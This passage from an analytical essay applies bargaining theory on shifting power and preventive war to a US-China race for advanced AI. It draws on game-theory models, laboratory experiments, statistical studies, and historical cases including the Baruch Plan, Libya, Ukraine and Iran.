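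For example, suppose the state starts out 20 percent sure that its opponent is stalling to grow stronger, and an opponent that isn't stalling still delays half the time. If a rising opponent always stalls, the state's suspicion grows to 33 percent after one delay, 50 percent after two and 67 percent after three. If the two sides would share the later surplus equally, as in the middle row of the table, the state would stop waiting after the third delay.

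An AI leader does not need to stall in this way, because its lead grows whether or not it keeps talking. But a trailing state would still have to interpret each canceled meeting. Even a leader with no bad intentions could exhaust the other side's patience by postponing talks too often.

### Learning more once a conflict has started

*The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2003) sets out the usual view. If two sides fight because they disagree about who is stronger, the war ends once they have learned enough about each other. They learn from each other's offers and from the battlefield. Either side can bluff in negotiations, but neither can fake the result of a battle.

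Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba (2011), in *Information, Commitment, and War*, combine this kind of uncertainty with shifting power and get a different result. In their model, what a state learns by fighting can give it a reason to fight on. Suppose a state enters a war unsure whether its opponent will grow unacceptably strong, and the fighting convinces it that the opponent will. A ceasefire now looks worse than it did at the start, because it would give the opponent time to grow. The state's war aims expand as its confidence rises, and a settlement can become less likely the longer the war lasts. Wolford and colleagues expect learning to end wars only where there is no shift in power to worry about.

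Two AI powers that attacked each other's networks or data centers would learn a lot about each other. Suppose the trailing state found that the leader could rebuild within weeks and keep pulling ahead. If the two states had fought because they disagreed about their relative strength, this discovery should lead the trailing state to settle on worse terms. But if the trailing state had fought because it feared falling further behind, the same discovery could lead it to escalate.

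### What Britain learned about Hitler

Powell uses the 1930s to show that a state can also become more willing to fight as it learns what its rival wants. In standard models where uncertainty is the only cause of war, a fully informed state always prefers to make concessions. For most of the decade, Britain's behavior fit these models. After Germany annexed Austria, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, thought this might be only the first step in an eastward expansion, but he advised against rushing to conclusions. Britain and France made increasingly large concessions, hoping to find one that would satisfy Hitler.

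The outbreak of the war does not fit, because Britain made concessions while it was unsure of Hitler's aims and stopped when it was sure. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, the British became more confident about what he wanted, and they were not willing to give it to him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain that if Hitler was serious about taking territory in the east, Britain had no way to satisfy him.

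However, Germany was also unsure about Britain, which gives some support to the opposite view. Hitler told his commanders on August 22 that the West would probably not intervene. He ordered the attack on Poland for August 26, but canceled the order within four hours, after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. Powell thinks Hitler would probably not have pressured Poland that spring if he had known Britain would stand firm.

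But Powell thinks better information in Berlin in 1939 would only have postponed the war until Germany was more ready for it. Hitler expected Germany's relative strength to peak between 1943 and 1945, and in the summer of 1940 he attacked Britain because it was standing firm. Powell acknowledges that his view is a judgment about something that never happened.

The British case is about intentions, and Hitler's were unusually bad. A trailing state might instead find out that the leader means it no harm. Suppose that in the worked example the shift to 0.9 is certain, but the leader could be one of two kinds. A restrained leader would always leave the trailing state 0.40 per period, and an exploitative one would leave it 0.08. If the leader again hands over everything in the first period, the trailing state accepts as long as it puts the chance of exploitation below about 36 percent. So a trailing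 state that is certain of its decline can still accept a deal if it is fairly confident that the leader will be restrained. But a promise of restraint won't give it that confidence, since an exploitative leader would make the same promise.

Intentions can also change when a new leader takes office. The World (2021) describes Schub's argument that a state has good reason to choose peace when its rival is about to change leaders and nobody knows what the next leader will want. The new leader may be more peaceful. If not, the weapons the state bought in the meantime will still be useful in a later war.

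The argument works when a state can keep up with its rival while it waits, which a trailing state in AI might not be able to do. In the worked example, if the trailing state waits one period to see who leads its rival next, the most it can hope to keep falls to 0.28, or to 0.08 if the new leader sets the terms. The United States changes presidents every four or eight years, so China can hope for a friendlier one, but by then the American lead may be much larger.

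### When a visible build-up keeps the peace

In most of the models so far, power shifts without anyone choosing it. But governments often choose to become stronger, and then a clear view of the future can prevent war. Monteiro and Alexandre Debs argue, in a theory Monteiro summarizes in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, that economic growth rarely causes large, rapid shifts in power and that most of them come from military investment. Such investment takes time to produce results, so a rival that can see it can attack before the new weapons are ready. A government that foresees this will not invest, so there is no shift and no war.

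In the worked example, the leader is deciding whether to try to raise its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.9. If it tries and the trailing state attacks immediately, the leader can expect 0.48 per period. If it holds back, the two sides can divide the benefits according to today's balance, which gives the leader between 0.48 and 0.68. The leader does better by holding back if it believes the trailing state would attack. It has reason to believe this, because attacking is worth 0.32 to the trailing state and waiting is worth at most 0.316.

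If conflict would destroy half of what is at stake, the trailing state would rather accept the shift than fight. Its threat to fight then stops working, and the leader could build openly.

Secrecy is more dangerous in this theory, because a government may build in secret if it expects to finish before anyone notices, and a rival that knows this may attack on suspicion alone. Debs and Monteiro add that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not arming. One reason could be that effective attacks deter most real programs, so a larger share of the remaining suspects is innocent. Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which the Bush administration justified by citing weapons programs that turned out not to exist.

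Not everyone accepts their reading of that war. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a blog post by their Yale colleague Kocher, drew several comments on this point. One cites the political scientist David Lake, who argued that nearly everyone, including everyone in the administration, was convinced that Iraq was developing such weapons, and asked where the uncertainty was. But their theory only requires that one side cannot reliably observe what the other is doing, and a government in that position can still be certain and wrong. A state trailing in AI might likewise act on a confident but mistaken belief that the leader is about to pull away.

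### Is AI a build-up or ordinary growth?

Kocher illustrates the distinction with Japan and West Germany in the 1980s. Their economies were growing quickly relative to America's, but neither government built a powerful military or nuclear weapons, and the United States never treated them as a security threat. Iran's economy was, if anything, declining when he wrote, but a decision to build a nuclear weapon would have transformed its position by protecting it from an American invasion.

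AI has features of both. Building data centers is a deliberate investment that takes time and is hard to hide. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that outsiders can use satellite images and public sources to estimate how much capacity a country has. Export controls are also deliberate, and the American government announces them. If AI power came only from these sources, Debs and Monteiro's argument would suggest that a trailing state could hope to deter the leader from pulling too far ahead.

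But much of the investment is commercial. Companies build data centers to sell AI services, and many would do so without any military use in mind. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, notes that commercial developers lead much of the most advanced work and often follow timelines that differ from their governments'. China would therefore have to threaten a government that does not make most of the decisions, and the threat would have to be large enough to outweigh the expected profits of a whole industry. If the threat fails, the lead grows much as it would through ordinary economic growth, and the commitment problem returns.

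Even the visible part is hard to interpret. A satellite photograph of a data center does not show whether the center is running a customer service chatbot or designing weapons. In another essay in that collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so closely connected, and often so similar, that inspectors could not tell them apart without looking into a country's economic and military secrets.

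Other parts of an AI program, such as the algorithms a data center is running or what a rival's best systems can do, are much harder to see from a distance. Spies inside the leading project could reveal a good deal, but their government would have to worry about what they were missing. This is the kind of hidden investment that Debs and Monteiro think leads to war.

Kreps concludes that the greatest danger is a long, murky period before AGI. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply unsure of each other and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks a faster race could be safer if governments could follow each other's progress through published test results, the amount of computing power in use and what companies disclose about their models.

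This would probably reduce misunderstandings about the current gap, but it would also show the trailing state how quickly it was falling behind. Kreps blames ambiguity for the fear of facing a stronger adversary later, but in the worked example the fear is greatest when the trailing state is certain about what is coming. A faster race also shortens the period in which the leader can make secure payments. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent.

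### When uncertainty makes every fixed bargain unsafe

Other work suggests that uncertainty about strength can itself make peace less stable. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (Taylor 2024) models a government that offers rebels a share of a country's resources. After the offer, a random event makes the rebels stronger or weaker, and both sides see the result. Each side can then accept the offer or fight, but neither can change the terms. Neither side knows anything the other doesn't, so any war in the model comes from uncertainty about future strength.

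Peace is certain only if the government would accept the split even when the rebels turn out as weak as possible, and the rebels would accept it even when they turn out as strong as possible. The wider the range of possible outcomes, the more each side could end up demanding. Above a critical level of uncertainty, no split satisfies both conditions, even if the two sides start out equally strong and the random event favors neither on average. For example, if conflict destroys a fifth of the resources and the sides start out even, no split guarantees peace once the event could raise either side's chance of winning by more than 12.5 percentage points.

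In Taylor's model, when uncertainty is low, the government responds to a rise in it by offering the rebels more, which guarantees peace. Past a certain point, the government keeps more for itself and accepts some risk of war, which then grows with uncertainty. Taylor therefore favors measures that reduce uncertainty, such as the monitoring in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, though she finds that they add nothing once uncertainty is low enough for the government to prefer an offer that guarantees peace.

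The two states in the worked example would face the same difficulty if they had to agree on one permanent split before knowing whether the shift would come. The leader would insist on at least 0.72 if its chance rose to 0.9, and the trailing state would insist on at least 0.32 if nothing changed. These add up to 1.04, which is more than there is to divide.

Doubt could help in the earlier calculation because the terms could change later without a fight, whereas in Taylor's model only fighting can change them. She thinks her model fits countries where power usually changes hands through coups and uprisings, and civil wars in which it is hard to bring the two sides together. The United States and China can meet and revise an agreement, so her result applies less directly to them. It would matter more if they signed an AI treaty with limits that could not be adjusted, because any large surprise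 in AI progress would then leave one side wanting to break it.

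## Do people and states behave as the theory predicts?

Researchers have tested the theory of the commitment problem by paying people to play the bargaining game, surveying the public about imaginary crises, and searching history for wars that came just before a shift in power.

Kai Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* bears most directly on the lead-first argument, because Quek varied private information and the commitment problem separately. The commitment problem sharply raised the rate of conflict, but private information made no significant difference while power was shifting. If that holds for states, showing both governments the same evidence about the AI gap would do little to help them reach an agreement while both expect the gap to grow.

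### Playing the game for money

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) ran the largest set of variations, with 470 students in Nanjing. In each of 20 rounds, two players first divided 10 tokens and then another 10. The rising player proposed each split, and the declining player could accept it or fight. A fight cost each of them 5 tokens and gave the winner all 20. The declining player's chance of winning a fight fell from 80 percent in the first stage to 30 percent in the second.

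Fighting at once was therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player could hand over at most 10 tokens in the first stage and then had no reason to give up any in the second, so the theory predicts a fight every time. Abbink and his colleagues then changed one feature at a time.

| What the researchers changed | Theory predicts | Declining players who fought in the first stage |
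|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the baseline) | always a fight | 57 percent |
| Declining player starts with a 70 percent chance | no fights | 41 percent |
| Rising player's second offer is binding | no fights | 44 percent |
| A fight costs each player 9 tokens | no fights | 27 percent |
| A fight costs each player 1 token | always a fight | 72 percent |
| Players chat for two minutes before each round | always a fight | 29 percent |
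| The same pair plays all 20 rounds | always a fight | 37 percent |

The size of the shift, the binding promise and the cost of fighting all changed behavior in the direction the theory predicts. But the theory also predicts that each group will either always fight or never fight, and no group came close to always fighting.

Part of the reason is that, in the baseline, fighting is worth only slightly more than accepting. A declining player who rejects 10 tokens gives up a sure amount for a gamble worth 11 on average, and a cautious person might well keep the 10. When a fight cost only 1 token, the gamble was worth 15, and 65 percent of declining players fought even when the rising player offered all 10. When a fight cost 9 tokens, only 8 percent fought after the same offer. People seem to weigh the quantities in Powell's condition, but much less precisely than the model assumes.

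The binding promise is the most direct test of the commitment problem, and it helped less than the theory predicts. Rising players who could bind themselves still offered less than the necessary 11 tokens in 42 percent of cases, and 60 percent of those offers led to a fight. Even when the total was 11 or more, 32 percent of declining players fought. Rising players also earned no more with the promise, averaging 3.6 tokens a round against 3.7 in the baseline, while declining players' average rose from 10.2 to 11.8. A rising player who cared only about its own earnings would have had little reason to want the promise.

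In the baseline, rising players could announce on screen what they planned to offer in the second stage, and these announcements had no effect on whether the other player fought. Two minutes of free-form messages cut the rate of fighting by about half, though they were no more binding. Many pairs used the messages to agree on an equal division, in which the declining player got either 10 tokens in the first stage and none in the second, or 5 in each. The second arrangement requires the declining player to trust a stronger partner, but with chat, 31 percent of declining players fought after a first offer of 5, compared with 66 percent without it.

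This is the best laboratory evidence for the view that a leader and a trailing state could reach a deal that nobody enforces. However, a rising player who broke a promise to hand over 5 tokens gained 1 yuan, about 15 American cents, and a country that broke its word after winning a race to superintelligence would gain far more.

The game also differs from the AI rivalry in who starts out stronger. The declining player begins with the upper hand, as the United States did when China began to catch up economically, which is the case Abbink and his colleagues had in mind. A state trailing in AI is already behind, and in their game a player in that position would never have a reason to fight. The game has two equal stages, so the rising player can always hand over half of everything, or 10 tokens, before power shifts. Because fighting costs 5 tokens, fighting first is worth more than 10 only to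 a player whose chance of winning is above 75 percent. An AI leader that expects to pull away within a year or two has much less to hand over in time.

### When the future matters more

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Dustin Tingley used a game with no fixed end, which is closer to Powell's model. After each period, a computer decided at random whether the pair would go on to divide another prize. The chance of continuing was 0.3 for half of his 72 students and 0.7 for the other half. This chance stands in for the discount factor, because a player who expects more periods gives the future more weight. The rising player's chance of winning a fight went from 0.3 in the first period to 0.7 in every later one. A fight cost each player 0.2 of one period's prize, and the winner kept everything from then on.

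A declining player should accept any first offer of about 0.73 of the prize or more when the chance of continuing is 0.3, but should reject even the whole prize when the chance is 0.7.

Students played the experiment twice. The first time, they rejected opening offers about equally often whether the future was long or short. The second time, they rejected 63 percent when the future was long and 51 percent when it was short, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. The gap was clearer among generous offers of at least 0.7, which 61 percent of players with a long future refused, compared with 35 percent of those with a short one. McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, used a different model and also found that people chose risky conflict more often as the future became more important.

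These results support the least intuitive part of the theory, that patience can make a deal harder to reach, but they also suggest that people have to learn this. Tingley ran the long-future version again with students in a game theory class, some before and some after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture made higher opening offers and refused offers about 9 percent more often, though the sample was too small to rule out no difference in refusals. Tingley thinks that people with more experience of shifting power might learn the predicted behavior faster than his students did. If so, the muddled results from first-time players may understate how closely a government with professional advisers would follow the theory.

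Tingley's declining players also started out ahead, with a 0.7 chance of winning. Under the same rules, the theory would still predict that a player who started behind would refuse a deal. Suppose the rising player's chance of winning went from 0.6 to 0.9, as in the worked example, and the chance of continuing was 0.7. Fighting at once would be worth about 1.13 prizes to the declining player, and the best credible deal about 1.09. That margin is narrow, and in both experiments many people accepted a deal when the margin was narrow.

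### What the public makes of a promise

In *Rising Power on the Mind*, Tingley used a story instead of an abstract game. He told 1,372 American adults that the United States and another country shared an island, that the other country would soon be slightly or much more powerful, and that it was now asking for a small piece of the American side. Some also read that both countries would publicly commit to the new division.

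Respondents were most likely to reject the proposal when they expected a large shift and read nothing about a commitment. The public commitment removed the effect of the large shift entirely, although nothing in the story would have enforced the promise. Tingley's explanation is that many people expect governments to act consistently with what they have said, and care about this more than the theory predicts.

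He then gave 1,388 other Americans the opposite role. In their story, the United States had grown stronger since it agreed to divide the island, and they had to say whether it should demand more land. Most said no. Support for demanding more was highest when the gain in power was large and there had been no earlier public agreement. The story also said that many Americans were unhappy with the existing division. When Tingley left that line out in a separate experiment, support for taking more land disappeared.

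Commitment-problem models assume that the side that gains power will use it, so this finding supports people who think a leader could be trusted. It suggests that American voters would not push their government to exploit an AI lead, at least in a dispute over an unfamiliar island. But Chinese officials are the ones who would have to believe in American restraint, and Tingley's responses show how Americans judge a promise made to them and how they see their own country's power. Tingley notes that people tend to see another country's rise as a threat but rarely see their own country's rise that way. Americans who had no wish to exploit their lead might therefore be slow to understand why China feared it.

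Respondents' written explanations also varied a good deal. When the United States was the declining power, the most common reason was about using American strength while it lasted. Others wrote about the money and lives that would be lost in a war, and some wanted to negotiate or even sell the island. Governments are made up of people who disagree in these ways, but the models treat each state as a single calculating player.

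### Measuring a shift that governments expected

Historical cases have the high stakes that experiments lack, but the theory is about what leaders expected, and archives contain few usable estimates of that. Most data sets instead record how strong countries actually were.

One simple approach assumes that governments foresaw the change in power that followed. An online teaching chapter called *Commitment Problems* does this for pairs of countries between 1816 and 2010, leaving out pairs that had little chance of fighting. It scores each country with an index that combines population, industry and military resources. To measure the shift, it divides one country's score by the other's in two successive years, then divides the smaller ratio by the larger and subtracts the result from 1. For example, if the scores are 0.20 and 0.10 one year and 0.20 and 0.15 the next, the ratio falls from 2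 to 1.33 and the shift is 1 − 1.33/2, or about 0.33. Half of all shifts in the data are below about 0.05.

Countries were more likely to begin a military dispute in the year before a larger shift. The relationship is statistically significant, but so small that it makes almost no practical difference.

The method has two weaknesses that could hide a larger effect. Governments sometimes fear shifts in power that never happen, or fail to foresee real ones. And if a state attacks and succeeds in stopping a rival's rise, that rise never appears in the data, so the clearest cases of preventive war may look unrelated to any shift in power.

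Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power and used the forecasts to stand in for what leaders expected. They found that when a state's expected future chance of winning a war goes up, the other state in the pair becomes more likely to start one against it. The theory predicts this link, and the evidence for it comes from real wars.

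Such a forecast can differ from what leaders believed. It also relies on the kinds of power measured in past data, and an index of population, industry and armies would barely reflect a lead in AI. The finding therefore supports the general mechanism but does not show how strongly it would apply to a new technology whose military value is still disputed.

Small average effects can also mislead. *Revenge of the Experts*, an article from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), points out that most pairs of countries have no dispute, so almost any warning of war looks hysterical against the average for all pairs. *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict* proposes and statistically tests a similar conjecture, that the causes of conflict have tiny effects for most pairs but large and stable ones where conflict was already likely. The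 United States and China, with a live dispute over Taiwan, belong in the second group.

### Attacks on nuclear programs

Nuclear programs are the closest historical match to a race for decisive technology, because a successful one can change a country's position within a few years. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) collected every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive once it had them, and they would accept substantial harm to themselves to keep that country from getting them.

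Earlier violence between the two countries was one sign of such a threat. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, the journal version that Fuhrmann and Kreps published in 2010, its estimated effect was significant at the 1 percent level. According to FORRT's public database of replications, another team reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same estimate. That rules out a calculation error but doesn't test the choices that went into the data.

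The hardest choice is which attacks to count as seriously considered. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, describes several that came close. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, then called it off at the last minute. President Kennedy's officials discussed using Taiwanese saboteurs, and even tactical nuclear weapons, against China's program. The Soviet Union asked Washington to help it attack a South African plant in the 1970s. Researchers know about these plans because someone later talked or opened an archive. The count omits plans that stayed secret and cases in which a government gave up a nuclear program because it expected an attack.

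These missing cases may explain why Fuhrmann's history fits poorly with the statistical result. He writes that the United States did not bomb China and North Korea partly because of the military costs, and that India feared the world's condemnation. Such costs may do little to stop a government from planning an attack but much to stop it from carrying one out. A data set that includes both plans and attacks could easily obscure this difference.

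Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted the nuclear facilities of countries without nuclear weapons, mostly during wars already under way. Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 were the main exceptions when he wrote. In June 2025, Israel and the United States also bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

In most of these cases, a strong state attacked a weaker one that was trying to catch up. If China attacked the leading American AI projects, the state that was behind would be attacking the one ahead. The closest parallels are two failed efforts against Israel's reactor at Dimona. Libya looked for partners to strike it after 1981 and found none, and the missiles that Iraq fired at it in 1991 landed far away.

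All the strikes on countries without nuclear weapons hit non-democracies. Fuhrmann attributes this to other states finding democratic governments less threatening because courts and legislatures constrain them. This would support the lead-first argument, since the leader in AI is a democracy. But some plans that were never carried out targeted democracies. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967, and Pakistani officials considered striking Indian facilities in 1984. Domestic checks may have reassured Israel's and India's rivals less than the list of completed strikes suggests.

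### Refusing without fighting

Abbink and his colleagues acknowledge that losing a few yuan is nothing like losing hundreds of millions of lives in a war between the United States and China. Higher stakes could push behavior either way, because they make war more frightening but also make it harder to accept a future at the leader's mercy.

A larger difference is that the experiments let the declining player only accept the offer or fight. A trailing state in AI can turn down a treaty and go on building. In the Nanjing version where a fight cost 9 tokens, fighting had almost disappeared by the later rounds, and two nuclear powers might be just as cautious. But even if China thought a war would be far too damaging, it could still refuse to sign, because refusing would hurt it much less.

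Refusals of this kind are also almost absent from the statistics. Wars have dates and known participants, but researchers cannot easily count the agreements that one side never offered because it knew the other would not believe the promise. Preventive wars are rare, but that doesn't mean declining states usually accept the terms they are offered.

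## What happened when weaker states were asked to trust stronger ones?

Governments rarely record why they turned down an offer, so the best evidence on refused and broken promises comes from individual cases that officials and historians have described in detail. In 1946 the Soviet Union refused to rely on American restraint. Libya, Ukraine and Iran each gave something up in return for promises from stronger states, and each later came under attack. Western Europe accepted American leadership after the Second World War and prospered under it.

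### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. A new international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest.

The dispute was largely about the order of steps. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) proposed that countries first agree on a system of control, get it working and set the punishments for breaking its rules. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over the rest of its knowledge only after that. In the meantime, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own work on a bomb while the United States kept its bombs. The plan would also have prevented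 any state from vetoing the punishment of a violator.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first sign a ban on making, keeping or using atomic weapons. They would then have three months to destroy their stocks, the Australian delegation to the United Nations reported in a cable home. Governments would consider how to make sure that everyone obeyed the ban only after it took effect, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Gromyko also refused to give up the veto. Without it, the Soviet Union would have depended on the votes of other United Nations members, most of which were closer to Washington than to Moscow.

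Baruch told the commission that a country giving up "winning weapons" needed "more than words to reassure it". He meant the United States, but the Soviet Union could have said the same about the American promise to disarm later.

President Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, made the Soviets' case in a July 1946 letter reproduced on the website History Matters. He asked how Americans would have felt if Moscow had the atomic monopoly and offered to share its knowledge at a later time of its own choosing. He thought they would have responded as the Russians seemed to be doing, by making a counterproposal for the record and working hard on their own bomb. His comparison was a little unfair to Baruch, who wanted the treaty to fix the stages, so Washington could not have set the timing alone.

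Neither side changed its position over the next six months. The commission approved Baruch's proposals on December 31 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked them. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Stalin would probably have refused any version of the plan. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, he had ordered a crash program to build a bomb. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway finds from Stalin's cables that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely, though that does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies without any outside control. That looks more like a closed state's refusal to tolerate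 inspectors than a calculation about future American power. Yet forty years later, Gromyko gave both reasons. He was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

The American lead in 1946 was also shrinking. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the wartime science chiefs Vannevar Bush and James Conant expected it to last no more than three or four years. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Henry Stimson guessed between four and twenty years and called the lead a "momentary superiority". Stalin therefore had little reason to sign or to fight, because he could refuse and catch up. A state that expects to fall further behind in AI does not have that option. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review, notes that researchers mostly treat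 the Baruch Plan's failure as a caution. However, the plan is better evidence about the order of steps in a deal than about the effects of a growing lead.

### Libya, 2003 to 2011

On December 19, 2003, after nine months of secret talks with American and British officials, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. President George W. Bush said the same day that leaders who did this would find "an open path to better relations" with the United States. Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, did not get a treaty or a formal guarantee of his security.

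Libya moved first. In January 2004 an American plane carried nuclear documents and parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges from Libya to Tennessee. Washington lifted most of its sanctions later that year and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006. Both sides kept their promises for several years.

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi. As his forces advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi, the Security Council authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, and NATO began bombing his army. A month into the campaign, the American, British and French leaders wrote that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. The bombing lasted seven months, until rebels captured and killed him.

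Within days of the first strikes on Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry said that Washington had coaxed Libya into disarming with talk of security guarantees and better relations, then attacked it. The ministry called Libya's disarmament "a mode of aggression". In 2016, after North Korea's fourth nuclear test, its state news agency cited the fates of Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein. When John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, Pyongyang responded so angrily that Trump briefly canceled his summit with Kim Jong Un.

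These statements are partly propaganda. North Korea had tested two nuclear bombs before 2011, so Libya's example cannot explain why it wanted them, though the example may have made it harder to persuade North Korea to give them up.

Gaddafi also gave up less than the story suggests. Libya had not enriched any significant amount of uranium and had never assembled most of its centrifuges, so nobody can say whether it would have had a bomb by 2011. He wanted to escape sanctions that were hurting his oil industry, and he had been trying to settle his disputes with the West since the late 1990s. The intervention also had separate causes, mainly the uprising and the Arab League's call for a no-fly zone. There is no good evidence that anyone in Washington or London planned in 2003 to disarm him and then overthrow him.

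But a trailing state could find this more worrying than a trick. Bush and Tony Blair made the bargain, and a little over seven years later other leaders went to war over a crisis that neither man had foreseen. A sincere promise in 2003 could not protect Gaddafi from motives that arose later. His concession also shifted the balance of power against him, because it closed off the one route that might have made an attack on Libya too dangerous.

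### Ukraine, 1994 to 2022

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 of its strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, more than Britain, France and China had combined. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to send all the warheads to Russia for dismantling. In return, Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations and the United States would provide money.

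Ukraine wanted protection as well. On December 5, 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum. They promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and not to use force or economic pressure against it. They also promised to seek help for Ukraine from the Security Council if anyone attacked it with nuclear weapons or threatened to, and to consult if anyone questioned whether they were keeping these commitments.

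The Budapest Memorandum sets no penalty for violations and does not require any signatory to defend Ukraine. American negotiators offered "assurances" rather than "guarantees" because to them a guarantee implied a commitment to fight. Russia, the most likely violator, also had a veto on the Security Council.

Ukraine sent the last warheads to Russia by June 1996 and received the fuel. In 2014 Russia seized Crimea. When Ukraine called for the promised consultations, the American and British foreign ministers met their Ukrainian counterpart in Paris, but the Russian minister did not attend. Vladimir Putin argued that because Ukraine had just gone through a revolution, it might count as a new state with which Russia had signed nothing. Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea in March 2014 and one on its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the day after the invasion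 began.

The exchange of warheads for fuel and money worked because each side could deliver within a few years and see the other do the same. The promise about borders had to hold indefinitely, but it was broken after 19 years.

Russia did grow stronger in that time. Six days after signing in Budapest, it sent troops into its breakaway region of Chechnya and fought badly there. By 2014 it had oil money and a rebuilt army. In *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993), the political scientist John Mearsheimer had argued that Ukraine should keep nuclear weapons because nobody would give it a meaningful guarantee against Russia. He seems to have been right about the guarantee.

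Whether Ukraine could have kept the weapons is less clear. Moscow held the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed many months or longer to take control. It lacked a complete weapons industry to maintain the warheads, its economy was collapsing, and the West was threatening to isolate it. The historian Mariana Budjeryn shows in *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022) that Ukrainian officials knew the assurances were weaker than what they had asked for. They signed largely because refusing looked worse.

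Like Ukraine, Kazakhstan inherited Soviet warheads, sent them to Russia and received the same assurances on the same day, but Russia has not invaded it. Disarmament made attacking Ukraine less dangerous for Russia, but Russia also had motives specific to Ukraine. In 2014 protesters drove out a president friendly to Moscow, and Putin has written that Russians and Ukrainians are one people. Anyone judging a promise from a stronger neighbor needs to consider what that neighbor might later want, which is harder to forecast than its military strength.

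### Iran, 2015 to 2026

The 2015 nuclear deal set far more precise terms. Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, under close inspection. In return, the other governments would lift the sanctions they had imposed over its nuclear program.

Iran again moved first, removing about two-thirds of its centrifuges and shipping some 11 tons of enriched uranium to Russia. International inspectors confirmed this in January 2016, and sanctions relief began the same day.

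The negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal solved the veto problem that had divided Baruch and Gromyko, but only for violations by Iran. If any member of the deal formally complained that Iran was cheating, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so neither Russia nor China could protect Iran with a veto. The deal had no matching penalty if the United States walked out, and Iran's only remedy was to stop keeping its own promises.

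Iran had warning that the United States might abandon the 2015 nuclear deal. President Obama did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty, and in March 2015, during the talks, 47 Republican senators told Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within its main limits. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began to exceed them. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade.

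The balance of power had barely changed between 2015 and 2018, so a power shift cannot explain why Trump left the deal. Domestic politics explains it better. He had campaigned against the deal, which critics faulted for leaving out Iran's missiles and regional allies and for letting its main limits expire. The expiry dates raised a commitment problem in the other direction, because critics expected a richer Iran to enrich uranium freely once the limits ended.

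The shifting-power explanation fits the June 2025 attacks on Iran more closely. During 2024 Israel had crippled Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and damaged Iran's air defenses. Iran's conventional weakness gave its enemies an opportunity to act, and they had a reason to because it was closer than ever to a nuclear bomb. Israel attacked two days before a planned round of American-Iranian talks, and the United States joined the attack by bombing Iran's main enrichment sites.

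By December 2025, Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, had concluded that the Trump administration was not a suitable partner (Shine, 2025, *The Deadlock Surrounding Iran's Nuclear Program*). The two governments still negotiated again in early 2026. Trump's envoys met Iran's foreign minister in Geneva on February 26, and American and Israeli strikes began less than 48 hours later (Davenport, 2026, *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*).

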